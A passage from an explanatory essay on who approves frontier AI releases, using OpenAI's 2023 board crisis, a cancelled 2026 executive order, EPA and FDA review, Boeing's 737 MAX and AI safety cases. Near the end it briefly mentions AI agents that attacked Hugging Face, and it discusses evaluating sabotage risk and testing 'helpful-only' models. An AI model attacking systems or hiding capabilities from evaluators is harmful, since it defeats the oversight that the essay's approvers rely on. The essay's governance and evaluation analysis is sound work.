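The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024 (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion". It also found that the directors had acted "without advance notice to key stakeholders" and had not expected to destabilise the company. Although the new board released only a summary of a review it had commissioned itself,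 it had little reason to invent the finding that the old directors had the authority to fire Altman.

OpenAI's board could decide to fire Sam Altman but could not carry out the decision alone. It needed employees to keep working, Microsoft to keep cooperating and an interim chief executive willing to defend the firing, though none of them had a vote on it. A body that halts a release, including the nonprofit's present safety committee, could face the same problem because it too depends on the company's staff to carry out its order.

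The comparison between Sam Altman's firing and a delayed release has limits. WilmerHale found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A six-week delay to a model would affect fewer people's income and loyalties than the loss of a popular chief executive, so a mass resignation over it seems much less likely. OpenAI's employees could also leave unusually easily, because Microsoft had offered to hire all of them.

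It is also unclear whether consultation would have saved the decision. Microsoft or an investor might have told Altman before the vote, and the directors already distrusted him. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that the board seriously doubted whether it could believe Altman. The directors could still have privately estimated how staff and Microsoft would react, and prepared the evidence that their interim chief executive later demanded.

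### The signing that President Trump called off

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier AI models on the afternoon of 21 May 2026. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. A leaked draft of the order would have set up a voluntary system giving the government access to the most capable models for up to 90 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that limited this access to 30 days.

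Most of what the press has reported about Trump's change of mind on the AI executive order comes from unnamed people. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials had negotiated the order's wording for weeks and had briefed the leading AI companies. The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation* quotes a Politico interview in which one official claimed that all the companies had agreed to abide by the system.

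The central figure in these accounts is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's "AI and crypto czar" in late March. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* summarises the reporting by the Washington Post and Politico. Three officials had briefed Sacks on the draft, and he signalled that he could accept it. Late on Wednesday, he began to object that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks phoned Trump on Thursday morning without telling anyone and derailed the order.

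The reports conflict over when two other callers spoke to Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied publicly that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and that he still did not know what the order contained. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?* reports that Meta also said Zuckerberg's call came after the decision. The denials are on the record, while the claims come from unnamed sources, but both men had reason to avoid blame for the order's collapse. Semafor, also citing unnamed people, describes another route, through officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office.

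Whether Sacks was a hidden principal depends on how much his objection mattered. Trump was the declared ratifier and could refuse without anyone's permission. One of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the officials had simply misjudged an absent ratifier. But Trump signed a similar order 12 days later. In a note for the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called it "substantially the same" apart from the shorter period. A general dislike of regulation would not explain why Trump rejected one version and signed the other. An objection that officials could settle by shortening the period explains it better.

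The later reports also show why credit from an unnamed source needs checking. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) relays a claim that Sacks and a White House economic official pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. That clause was already in the draft that Trump refused to sign, so Sacks cannot have won it afterwards. The same article credits him with the reduction to 30 days, which did come later. Sacks then publicly praised the signed order, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The evidence suggests that he had real influence over Trump's decision, but it doesn't establish that he could have stopped an order Trump wanted to sign.

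### The arithmetic of one missing approver

Suppose a release has three declared approvers, each 95 per cent likely to agree. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, or about 86 per cent.

An undeclared approver who is 60 per cent likely to agree brings this down to

0.857 × 0.60 = 0.514, or about 51 per cent.

The developer still believes that its chance is 86 per cent, and may announce a launch date on what is nearly a coin toss.

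Approvers often talk to each other and read the same test results, so their decisions may not be independent. The overall chance of approval can rise to 60 per cent if the undeclared approver tends to agree when the others do, or fall to about 46 per cent if that person tends to object to whatever the others like. The developer's estimate is far too high in either case.

More work on the declared approvers would add little. Raising each one's chance of consenting from 95 to 99 per cent would improve the overall chance only from 51 to 58 per cent. Finding the undeclared approver and meeting enough of their concerns to raise their chance of consenting from 60 to 90 per cent would improve the overall chance to 77 per cent. A developer that only suspects such a person exists should still change its plan. If it thinks there is an even chance that they exist, it should estimate the overall chance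 at about 69 per cent, not 86. All these probabilities are invented, and a real team would have to guess its own.

### Questions that can uncover a hidden principal

A search should start before the first concession, and it needs at least four questions.

**Who could reverse this decision within a week?** A lawsuit or a new law would take longer, so this question identifies people with practical power. At OpenAI the reversal took four days, and the executive order collapsed in less than a day. For a model release, these people might include a cloud provider that can switch off the servers, or a donor who can always reach a minister by phone.

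**Who would lose money or be blamed if it goes wrong?** GeekWire reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", so Microsoft was likely to fight a decision that threatened OpenAI. In a release review, this could be a bank that would have to repair its systems if hackers got the model, or the official who would have to explain an attack to Congress.

The negotiators should go through the terms line by line and name the person who will carry out each task. If the deal requires a developer to screen every customer for the first 22 days, someone in sales or support has to do the screening, and that person may know that it would take 40 days.

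**Whose consent did past decisions need?** A developer can check the emails and calls from the last few releases to see who was involved, since an organisation chart shows only who should have been. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. Kahn cites press reports that the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to its Mythos model, although no formal licensing system existed at the time. A developer that had studied only the published rules would have missed both Bessent's role and the White House's.

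The negotiator should then separate people who could block the release themselves from people who could only persuade a declared approver. A cloud provider is in the first group, and Sacks, by most accounts, is in the second. When someone like Sacks objects, it is useful to show the decision-maker the objection and a reply while there is still time to change the text. Officials asked Sacks for his view, but his answer changed the night before the ceremony, so a negotiator should ask again shortly before signing and after any significant change in the terms.

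She should not contact everyone she finds. Each call increases the risk of a leak, and people she consults as a courtesy may come to expect a vote, as Simkin observed in unions. For many of them, she can privately estimate their reaction instead. Asking these questions identifies the people who mattered at OpenAI and in the White House, but this is weak evidence that the method works, because it is easy to design a search that would have succeeded in cases whose outcome is known.

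### Asking for a written statement of authority

Each side can also ask the other to state in writing what its negotiator can agree to alone, who must approve the rest, and who can overrule those approvers. An official might write that she can settle the testing schedule herself, that her director must approve the number of days, and that she knows of nobody else whose consent is needed. The last part matters most, because a negotiator who would stay silent about a deputy secretary whose consent is needed may hesitate to sign a statement that there is no such person.

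The request works less well when the answer is honest but incomplete. A head of safety who does not know about the promised computers would sign in good faith, and nobody can list in advance the employees who will revolt only after an announcement. In May 2026 the White House could have stated accurately that the president was the only person who had to sign, but the companies still would not have known whom he might listen to that morning.

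A written statement also has uncertain legal value. Courts sometimes hold a company to a promise by an employee who appeared to have authority. But the US Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that anyone who deals with the federal government bears the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority. A developer that relies on an official's letter should therefore check which law or delegation gives the official the power she claims. It should also ask for a new letter whenever she or her superiors change jobs.

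### When a late objection improves the decision

Some people with informal power are right to use it. A formal approver may have acted hastily or on poor information, and a late objection can make them reconsider. WilmerHale found that OpenAI's board had fired Altman without a full inquiry and without letting him respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". On this view, the staff and Microsoft corrected a rash decision that would have wrecked the company.

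Their pressure relied on the threat that the company would collapse, so it would have worked just as well if all the board's complaints had been true. Sutskever had prepared a report for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The board rehired Altman on 21 November, before WilmerHale's review began on 8 December.

Sacks's objections had some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback in a fast-moving field and that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one. They also question whether CAISI has the staff for such reviews, citing a period when developers released six models in three months. The signed order shortened the wait. Conner later described the arrangement as "de facto" licensing, which suggests that Sacks's main fear was reasonable.

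Officials answered several of Sacks's points, saying that the draft did not cover minor updates and that the order would not bind a future administration in any case, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. Sacks could have tested those answers when the officials briefed him. Because he waited until the last night, the companies and agencies had no chance to respond before Trump decided. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that without an order the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms set case by case.

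Bringing such people in earlier also has a drawback. Four months after the failed signing, Zuckerberg drafted the voluntary AI accord that Trump and six technology companies signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Someone who writes the text is less likely to sabotage it, but Zuckerberg also runs one of the companies the accord is supposed to restrain.

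A release team can allow for late objections without giving every objector a veto. If an engineer discovers the night before launch that a safeguard fails, the team should stop and listen to her, even though she has no formal vote. A partner company that waits until that night to demand a lower price has brought no new evidence about safety. The team can ask both for written reasons and pass them to the declared approvers, who decide whether to reopen the terms.

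## Choosing the decision rule, the deadline and the number of approvers

The release team and the approvers should settle the rules of the review before it starts, because those rules determine what effect a late objection has when the team passes it to the approvers. They have to decide what the approval covers, who may refuse it, how to treat an approver who doesn't respond, how long the review lasts, whether an approver may change the terms, and whether a refusal needs reasons and can be appealed.

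### What the approval covers

An approval can cover a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), its safeguards, who may use it or what they may use it for. If an agency approves only the weights, the developer can switch on the model's hacking functions the next day without breaching the approval. If the agency also approves the safeguards, a list of forty companies and their permitted uses, the developer needs new approval to add another company. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the agency should judge the model as though it had no safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

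The uses a reviewer considers can change its decision, as American regulation of new chemicals shows. Until 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically looked only at known uses and those the manufacturer intended. Congress then told it to consider reasonably foreseeable uses as well. According to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016), staff had provisionally decided to regulate 199 of the chemicals then under review, 43 of them only because of concerns about foreseeable uses. A developer seeking approval to sell a model for repairing software should therefore expect questions about using it to break into software.

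The approval should also state which later changes need another review. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act would require an NSA review before the first release and again after "substantial modifications". The developer and the approver could avoid many disputes over that phrase by listing examples. For example, further training, a weaker filter or a new class of customers would need a review, but a price change would not.

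### Who may say no

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the term to compare systems of government. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) explains that adding a veto player can shrink the set of possible changes or leave it the same. It cannot enlarge the set, because any change must still satisfy all the existing veto players.

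In the earlier example, the developer will accept up to 30 days of restricted access and the agency requires at least 15. If a second agency with a veto requires at least 22, only periods of 22 to 30 days can pass. If it requires only 12, its veto changes nothing, because the first agency already rejects anything below 15. Tsebelis would say that the other veto players have "absorbed" the second agency. His example is the French president, whose power to refuse government decrees makes no difference when he belongs to the parliamentary majority. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees, and it had to introduce them as ordinary bills.

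A team that wants fewer obstacles should therefore find out which approver is strictest on each issue before trying to remove any. Removing an absorbed approver, one who would accept any terms the others all accept, saves time but does not widen the range of possible terms. It may also make the review less safe, because an approver who wants the same thing as her colleagues may still notice a flaw they missed. Tsebelis's theory does not cover this risk, since it concerns only what approvers want.

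Combining the approvers into a committee that decides by majority also reduces the number of vetoes. The member states of the European Union similarly replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting for many decisions in 1987. Tsebelis credits the change with hundreds of new laws and the completion of the single market within five years.

Absences can undo the benefit of majority voting. If a committee has eight members and a release needs five votes in favour however many attend, three absences give each of the remaining five a veto. The European Parliament had this problem with votes that required a majority of all its members, and its leaders responded by concentrating votes on Wednesdays. A committee on a short deadline can let members vote remotely or name deputies.

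### What silence means

A veto protects whatever happens by default. If a model needs approval from two officials before release, either can block it by doing nothing. If the model will be released unless both officials agree to stop it, one official's inaction is enough to ensure its release. The same officials, with the same opinions, would release many more models under the second rule. Tsebelis observes that whether people like stability depends on whether they like the status quo, and the same is true of vetoes. Adding vetoes therefore makes release decisions more cautious only if the vetoes block releases rather than attempts to stop them.

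Congress reversed the default for new chemicals in 2016. Before then, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA, unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Since 2016, the company has had to wait for the EPA to make a finding. When the EPA knew too little about a chemical, it used to drop the case and the company could go ahead, but a lack of information is now a ground for restricting the chemical.

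The 90-day deadline remained, but missing it no longer lets the chemical onto the market. The EPA must instead refund the company's fees and still make a decision. GAO found that typically less than 10 per cent of the new chemical reviews the agency completed from 2017 to 2022 were done within 90 days. The EPA mainly blamed a lack of staff and other resources. In *Bloomberg Environment*, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell argued that the slow reviews had kept older and often less sustainable chemicals on the market. The firm advises chemical companies, but its argument fits Tsebelis's theory, since blocking a new product protects the old one.

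Companies seldom held the EPA to its deadline in the first months of the new law. By September 2016 the agency had 291 unfinished cases from before the change, and in every one the company had asked it to suspend the 90-day deadline. The EPA said it needed the time to negotiate restrictions or examine new information. A company had good reason to agree to a suspension if the alternative was a quick decision against it.

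The American AI Security Act's non-objection rule would work more like the old chemicals law. But a developer that hopes to sell to the government might also agree to pause the review period, and the 60-day maximum would then do little to limit delay. By contrast, a US Senate bill would ban deployment unless the developer complies with a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Neither bill had become law by late November 2026.

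*Certified Safe (2024)* argues for requiring approval of frontier AI but accepts that an effective system would need significant preparation first. The EPA's experience supports that caution. If an agency must approve every release but has too few reviewers, developers will have to wait whether or not their models are dangerous.

### How two reviewers change the result

Suppose developers propose 100 releases, of which 10 are unsafe. One reviewer catches 7 of the 10 unsafe releases and wrongly blocks 9 of the 90 safe ones.

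With a second reviewer who is equally accurate and makes her mistakes independently, the results depend on the decision rule. If either reviewer can block a release, an unsafe model gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time, so they catch 9.1 of the 10 unsafe models. But a safe model gets through only if neither raises a false alarm, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, so they block 17.1 of the 90 safe ones. If both must object to stop a release, they catch 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9 unsafe models and block 0.1 × 0.1 × 90 = 0.9 safe ones.

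| Rule | Unsafe releases caught, of 10 | Safe releases blocked, of 90 | Share of blocked releases that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7 | 9 | 44% |
| Two reviewers, either can block | 9.1 | 17.1 | 35% |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 4.9 | 0.9 | 84% |
| Five reviewers, any can block | almost 10 | 36.9 | 21% |

Giving the second reviewer a veto catches 2.1 more unsafe releases and blocks 8.1 more safe ones. The veto is worthwhile if releasing one unsafe model does more harm than blocking about four safe ones. Most people would accept that exchange for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but they might not for one whose worst likely failure is a leak of customer data. Five reviewers with independent vetoes would catch nearly every unsafe model but block about 41 per cent of the safe ones, even though each reviewer correctly approves nine in ten safe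 models.

Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* reviews earlier research on government agencies that found the same trade-off. Requiring several approvals keeps more bad products off the market but also leads officials to reject more good ones. Letting any one of several officials approve a product does the reverse.

These figures hold only if the reviewers make independent mistakes. Suppose both read the same developer report, which omits the flaws in three of the unsafe models. If they rely on it entirely and always reach the same conclusion, they catch 7 unsafe models and block 9 safe ones, as one reviewer would, so the second approver adds no protection.

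The result is even worse if the reviewers miss the same three dangers because the report omits them, but raise false alarms about different safe models. Together they would catch 7 unsafe releases and block 17.1 safe ones, so the second veto would block 8.1 more safe releases without catching any more unsafe ones. Before adding a reviewer, the team should ask what she will examine that the first reviewer did not, such as the model itself.

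### How the rule changes what developers submit

The example also assumes that developers propose the same 100 releases under every rule. In practice they will hold some back if they expect a refusal. In Carpenter and Ting's formal model of this choice, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can run up to two tests, whose results the regulator sees, and then apply for approval or give up. Testing and applying both cost money, and the regulator has a higher standard than the company.

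In this model, companies with the best early results apply soonest. Those with weaker results either withdraw or keep testing, hoping for a better record. The regulator can discourage companies from submitting the worst products, but it cannot reliably separate products just below its standard from those that meet it.

Carpenter and Ting also predict that after a short period of testing, wrongly approved products will come disproportionately from companies that can test cheaply, which are usually large. After a long period, they should come more often from small companies with high testing costs. Data on US drug approvals over 25 years consistently supported these predictions, although observational data cannot rule out other explanations. If the pattern holds for AI, an approver should be especially careful with a large developer that applies after little testing. The comparison is imperfect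 because their model assumes that the regulator sees every test result, whereas an AI developer may run many tests privately and report only the best results.

Approvers are also hard to judge by their refusals, because developers choose which models to submit. Suppose a strict reviewer leads developers to withhold five of the ten unsafe models. She catches 3.5 of the other five and still blocks 9 safe ones. The share of her refusals that are correct falls from 44 to 28 per cent, so she looks less accurate, even though the number of unsafe models that reach the public has halved, from 3 to 1.5.

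### How long the approver has

Five reviews of 30 days each take 150 days if they run one after another and 30 days if they all start together. But when they run together, all five teams do the work even if the first would have refused, and one team may demand a change that the others then have to check. If a reviewer asks for a new filter on day 30 and the other four need another 30 days to examine it, the process takes 60 days, which is still much less than 150.

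Simultaneous reviews finish only when the slowest reviewer does. If each of the five reviewers has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all five do is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). A developer that needs every consent should therefore not announce a launch for day 31. It could start with the review most likely to end in refusal and then run the other four together, which would take 60 days but might save four teams from wasted work.

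A long review can harm others besides the developer. Hospitals and banks might use a model to find and repair weaknesses in their software, and they remain exposed until it is released. A hasty approval can give attackers a dangerous model before anyone has understood it. Researchers have estimated both kinds of harm in drug regulation, though neither estimate is firm. In a memorandum, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003 to the painkiller Vioxx, which the agency had approved. Another researcher estimated that the late arrival of the heart drug alprenolol had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the Vioxx memorandum controversial and say that the alprenolol estimate lacked a rigorous statistical method.

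Regulators don't feel the harms of approval and delay equally. When an approved drug kills people, investigators can often find out who approved it, but the victims of a delay are much harder to identify. In *Judged in Hindsight*, Malladi (2020) models a regulator whom others will judge after the results are known, and who limits or delays approval even when she isn't waiting for more information. An official reviewing a frontier model may face similar incentives, so a developer should ask the official what she expects to learn from each extra week of review.

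Deadlines can reduce that kind of delay, but they can also produce bad approvals. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadline were more likely to develop serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers published corrections but maintained their main conclusion. An AI agency could avoid this by referring any case that misses its deadline to a named senior official, who would have one more week to decide. That would put pressure on the reviewers without releasing the model automatically.

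Some developers may also get faster decisions than others, even from honest officials. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator who keeps learning about a product and faces political pressure to approve it. In the model, companies that submit more applications can expect quicker approvals, even if their safety reputations are below average. Companies that enter a market early also wait less than later rivals, even when the later products are better. So faster approvals for large developers would not prove that an AI agency is corrupt, but the agency should publish its review times so that smaller companies can see the difference.

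### Whether the approver may change the terms

A proposer has considerable power when the approver can only accept or reject. Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (1978) studies public spending decisions in which one group makes the proposal and voters can only say yes or no. For example, if rejection would leave the schools with almost no money, officials can propose a larger budget than most voters want and still win.

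Suppose an approver thinks 30 days of restricted access is right, and considers a period that is too long as bad as one that is too short by the same amount. The developer wants as few days as possible. If rejecting its proposal would lead to 55 days of restricted access, the approver will accept anything from 5 to 55 days, so the developer proposes 5. If rejection would lead to 35 days, she will accept only 25 to 35, so the developer has to propose 25. If she could amend the proposal, she would change it to 30 days.

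In 1987, Oregon changed what happened when voters rejected a school district's budget. Until then, a rejection often left the district with little or no local funding. From 1987 to 1990, the district could keep at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal) found that this made it much harder for officials to win approval for large budgets by threatening low funding. An approver of AI releases who cannot amend the terms should likewise ask for a tolerable fallback, such as a further month of access for existing testers while the developer prepares another proposal.

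If several bodies have to approve the same agreement and have a right to amend it, each change reopens the talks. One compromise is to agree on a short list of permitted conditions at the start. An approver could then choose a period of 20, 30 or 40 days, or remove a hacking function, without reopening the rest of the agreement.

### Bringing ratifiers in early

Congress has combined a ban on amendments with early consultation in its trade votes. Under the fast-track procedure, created in 1974, the president consults Congress during the talks, and Congress then votes yes or no within a fixed period. Committees can press for changes before the president submits the final bill. During the Tokyo Round of trade talks, they held mock drafting sessions on the bill to carry out the agreement. In 1979 the House passed the bill by 395 to 7 and the Senate by 90 to 4. The failed promise on the American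 Selling Price came from the previous round, before the procedure existed.

The procedure works only as long as the ratifier consents to it. In 2008 President Bush sent Congress a trade agreement with Colombia without the House leadership's consent. The House voted to suspend the deadline, and Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011. A board could similarly suspend an agreed timetable if a chief executive tried to use it to force a vote on a model that the directors had barely discussed.

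The Senate took a more direct part in arms control. By 1985 it had failed to approve three nuclear treaties that American presidents had signed in the 1970s. Its leaders then set up the Arms Control Observer Group, a bipartisan group of senators who travelled to the talks in Geneva. The senators received briefings and met negotiators from both sides, but did not negotiate themselves. In 1988 the Senate approved the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles by 93 to 5, and in 1992 it approved the first strategic arms reduction treaty by 93 to 6.

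The observers probably helped, since the administration learned of objections early and other senators could ask colleagues they trusted. But relations with Moscow had also improved greatly since the 1970s, and Republican presidents had negotiated both treaties, which made it easier for conservative senators to support them, so no one can tell how many votes the observers changed. In 1999, when the group was no longer very active, the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. That fits the idea that early involvement helps, although the parties were also more divided by then.

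Early involvement can compromise an approver's judgement. A director who spends two months helping to design a model's safeguards will later have to judge her own work. She may also like the people she has worked with, and a refusal would waste their effort and hers. The Senate had some protection because only a small share of its members were observers, and the others could still vote the treaties down. A committee of three directors would lose much more independence if all three joined the talks. The committee could send one director who reports back but does not vote, or tell the negotiators its limits at the start and stay out of the drafting.

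### Advisers without a veto

The FDA's review of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows both the risk of close cooperation and the weakness of advice without a veto. The drug's maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail, but later reported that one had shown a benefit at a high dose. FDA staff worked closely with Biogen to interpret the results, and the two wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's independent advisers. A dissenting review by an FDA statistician accompanied it.

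In November 2020 the FDA asked the advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. None said yes, ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned. The FDA based its approval on the argument that the drug reduced plaques in the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the advisers to vote on that basis for approval.

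A congressional investigation later criticised the FDA's cooperation with Biogen, while the agency's own review found it appropriate. The agency's scientific argument also gained some support when lecanemab, another drug that removes the plaques, modestly slowed patients' decline in a later trial. But the advisers had no power to make the FDA wait for that evidence.

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) examines whether approval can increase consumers' initial confidence in a product. Approving aducanumab against the advisers' recommendation did little to persuade others. Several large hospitals declined to offer the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen, its maker, announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

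An AI developer may similarly want an advisory panel's endorsement while keeping the final decision for itself. The panel should then insist on voting on the developer's actual reason for releasing the model, even though the developer could still overrule the vote. If the panel rejects a model because its hacking tests were inadequate, and the chief executive decides to release it because the first customers are all trustworthy, the panel should get to consider that argument before the launch.

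### Reasons and appeals

If the approver gives reasons for a refusal, the developer can decide whether to change the safeguards, choose different customers or abandon the release, and others can check whether the approver applied the agreed standard. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the US government can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without publishing its reasons or following fixed thresholds. Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, but supporters of strict review have reason to make the same complaint, because officials who don't have to explain their refusals can also approve a release without explanation. If the reasons include details that would help attackers, the approver can publish a summary and give the full version to people with security clearance.

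Appeals matter because many refusals will be mistaken. In the example with 100 releases, 9 of the single reviewer's 16 refusals concern safe models. If the developer can appeal every refusal to a second, equally accurate reviewer who decides afresh, a model stays blocked only if both reviewers object. The results are then the same as under a rule that requires both objections to block a release. The appeals clear 8.1 of the safe models but also 2.1 of the unsafe ones. A government that allows such appeals may weaken the first reviewer's veto much more than it intends.

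The appeal body could instead ask only whether the reviewer followed the rules and had evidence for her reasons. It would then correct fewer honest mistakes but also release fewer dangerous models. The rules should also specify who may appeal. Developers will challenge refusals, but they have no reason to challenge an approval that lets an unsafe model out. An agency that wants such approvals challenged has to give someone outside the company, such as a dissenting tester, the right to appeal and enough time to do so before the launch.

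## Giving an outside approver evidence it can check

No outside approver built the model it is judging, and most of what it knows comes from the company that wants its consent. A dissenting tester can challenge an approval only if she has found a flaw, and she may never find one if the developer chooses everything she sees. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts AI regulators with American nuclear inspectors, who work inside the plants and see monitoring data in real time, and with drug regulators, who receive trial plans before testing starts. AI regulators mostly rely on what developers disclose, especially about models that a company uses only internally.

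### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in March 2017. The plane had software called MCAS that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. In the early design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds too. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA still contained the old limit. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died.

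The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. According to a 2020 US House committee report, a Boeing test pilot once took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who decided how much training pilots would need. One of them had just discovered how the software now behaved when he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A jury later acquitted him of fraud.

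An applicant can therefore mislead an approver even when its representative believes what he says. The FAA had a veto and could demand documents, but neither power helped while the officials who needed to know about the change hadn't heard of it. Most testers of AI models have less power than the FAA had.

### What the approver should ask to see

An approver should test the version that users will get, and the developer should state in writing which version produced each result. If the developer later retrains the model, the approver can see which results are out of date. Revised documents need the same version tracking. For example, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published the differences between its two reviews (METR, 2026).

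The approver also needs to test the model with its safeguards on, to learn whether they work, and with them off, to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. A tester with only the finished product may see the model refuse a dangerous request and wrongly conclude that it is unable to help. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can prevent this mistake by providing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests, and disabling the filters around it.

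Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. At the lowest, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, with little background information. At the middle level, they also get substantial information about the model and see some internal data, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the highest, they can examine all its internal workings, retrain it and read comprehensive documentation. The lowest level might suit a minor update. Charnock and colleagues suggest the highest for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. Any approver with a veto is in that position, but testers often get only the lowest level.

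Outside evaluators also often get too little time. The evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, although some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they have little time to design new ones for an unfamiliar ability or repeat one that broke.

The approver should ask for failed and abandoned tests as well as successful ones, preferably as a list of every test the developer planned. Internal documents are also useful because staff wrote them for their own work rather than to persuade an approver. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

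Finally, the approver needs the right to publish her conclusions, or at least to report a disagreement to someone who can act on it. Otherwise the developer can tell customers that an outside body examined the model and leave out that the body objected.

### The safety case

A safety case arranges this evidence so that an approver can accept or reject it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

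A safety case begins with a claim, for example that releasing a model to forty named companies for 22 days will not help anyone break into a protected network. The argument explains why the claim should be true. It might be that the filters block almost all requests for such help, the developer checks who each customer is, and its staff can cut off a suspicious account within an hour. Each step needs evidence, such as test results for the filters and a timed drill for the staff.

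The document should also list the conditions under which it no longer applies. This one might expire on day 23, or earlier if the developer adds a company, retrains the model or learns of a way to bypass the filters.

The approver can then challenge one step at a time. If the staff held their drill on a Tuesday morning, she can ask for another at three o'clock on a Sunday without rejecting the rest of the case.

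In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. These objections showed that an approver couldn't rely on Anthropic's argument that the model was safe, but they did not show that the model was dangerous. Ordinary readers could have checked little of this. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report depended substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that were not public.

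In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. It had already applied the idea less formally in August, when it held back its largest planned training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI also kept many other tasks involving its Astra models paused until they met a stricter security standard. A safety case would improve on a general promise of more evidence because it would have to state in advance what the evidence must show.

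The proposal would also move the check to a stage before release, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already active. But a model changes throughout its training, and a case that was sound in the first week may be out of date by the fourth, so the developer would need to renew it at fixed points. If OpenAI's own staff both write and accept the case, the requirement does not provide external approval.

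### How much a clean test record proves

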